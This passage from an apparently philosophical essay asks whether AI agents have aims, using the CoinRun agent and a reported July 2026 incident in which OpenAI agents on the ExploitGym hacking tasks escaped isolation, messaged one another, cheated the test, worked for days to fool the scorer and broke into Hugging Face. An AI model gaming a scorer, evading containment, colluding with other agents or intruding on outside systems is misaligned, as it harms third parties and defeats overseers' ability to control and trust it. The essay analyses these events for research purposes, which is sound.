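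The coin agent, like the torpedo that turns on its own ship, is a problem for the view that all the purposes are the designers'. Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced the failure, but a company that wanted an agent to collect coins could do so by accident. Calling it a malfunction would be accurate, but wouldn't explain why the agent avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the right.

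The agent had a behavioural goal, but it is less clear that it had an aim. Although it used what it saw to get past obstacles, it may have kept going right only out of habit, without trying to reach any result.

### What were OpenAI's agents after?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder wrote that, according to OpenAI, they did so to steal solutions. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Either motive could explain the break-in, so the investigators had to look at what else the agents did.

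According to METR, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators could study the messages and files along with the agents' actions and written reasoning.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating. They would have had little reason to continue if they had wanted only the solutions, but good reason to find out how the scorer worked if they expected it to reject answers they had got by cheating. METR also found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint projects to fool the scorer.

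This is a little like outcome devaluation. Nobody arranged the test, but the agents kept working when they had little further need for solutions.

The agents' messages are a kind of evidence that rats and pigeons can't provide. But we should treat them at least as cautiously as Anscombe treated people's statements of their intentions, because language models learn from text in which people explain their own motives. The messages are more convincing when the agents acted on them, as when they organised projects to fool the scorer and then carried them out.

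Training had rewarded high scores, but some of the agents may have had other aims. They could have wanted a high score because, unlike the network that played CoinRun, they could read and reason about how someone would score their work. But METR reports that some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, in order to provide information for the "collective". This is hard to explain if each agent wanted only a high score for itself. Perhaps some wanted the group to succeed, or thought they had already failed and had nothing to lose.

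A better test would be to give similar agents the same tasks in a secure simulation. The researchers could convince one group that the scorer checked only the final answer, and another that it also checked how the agents reached that answer. If METR is right, only the second group should keep studying the scorer after finding the solutions.

The investigators couldn't run this test on the model most involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records. Three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to a statement reprinted by beSpacific (2026). METR's conclusion about the motive is therefore a reasonable interpretation of what the agents did and wrote that week, but it hasn't had the kind of test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats.
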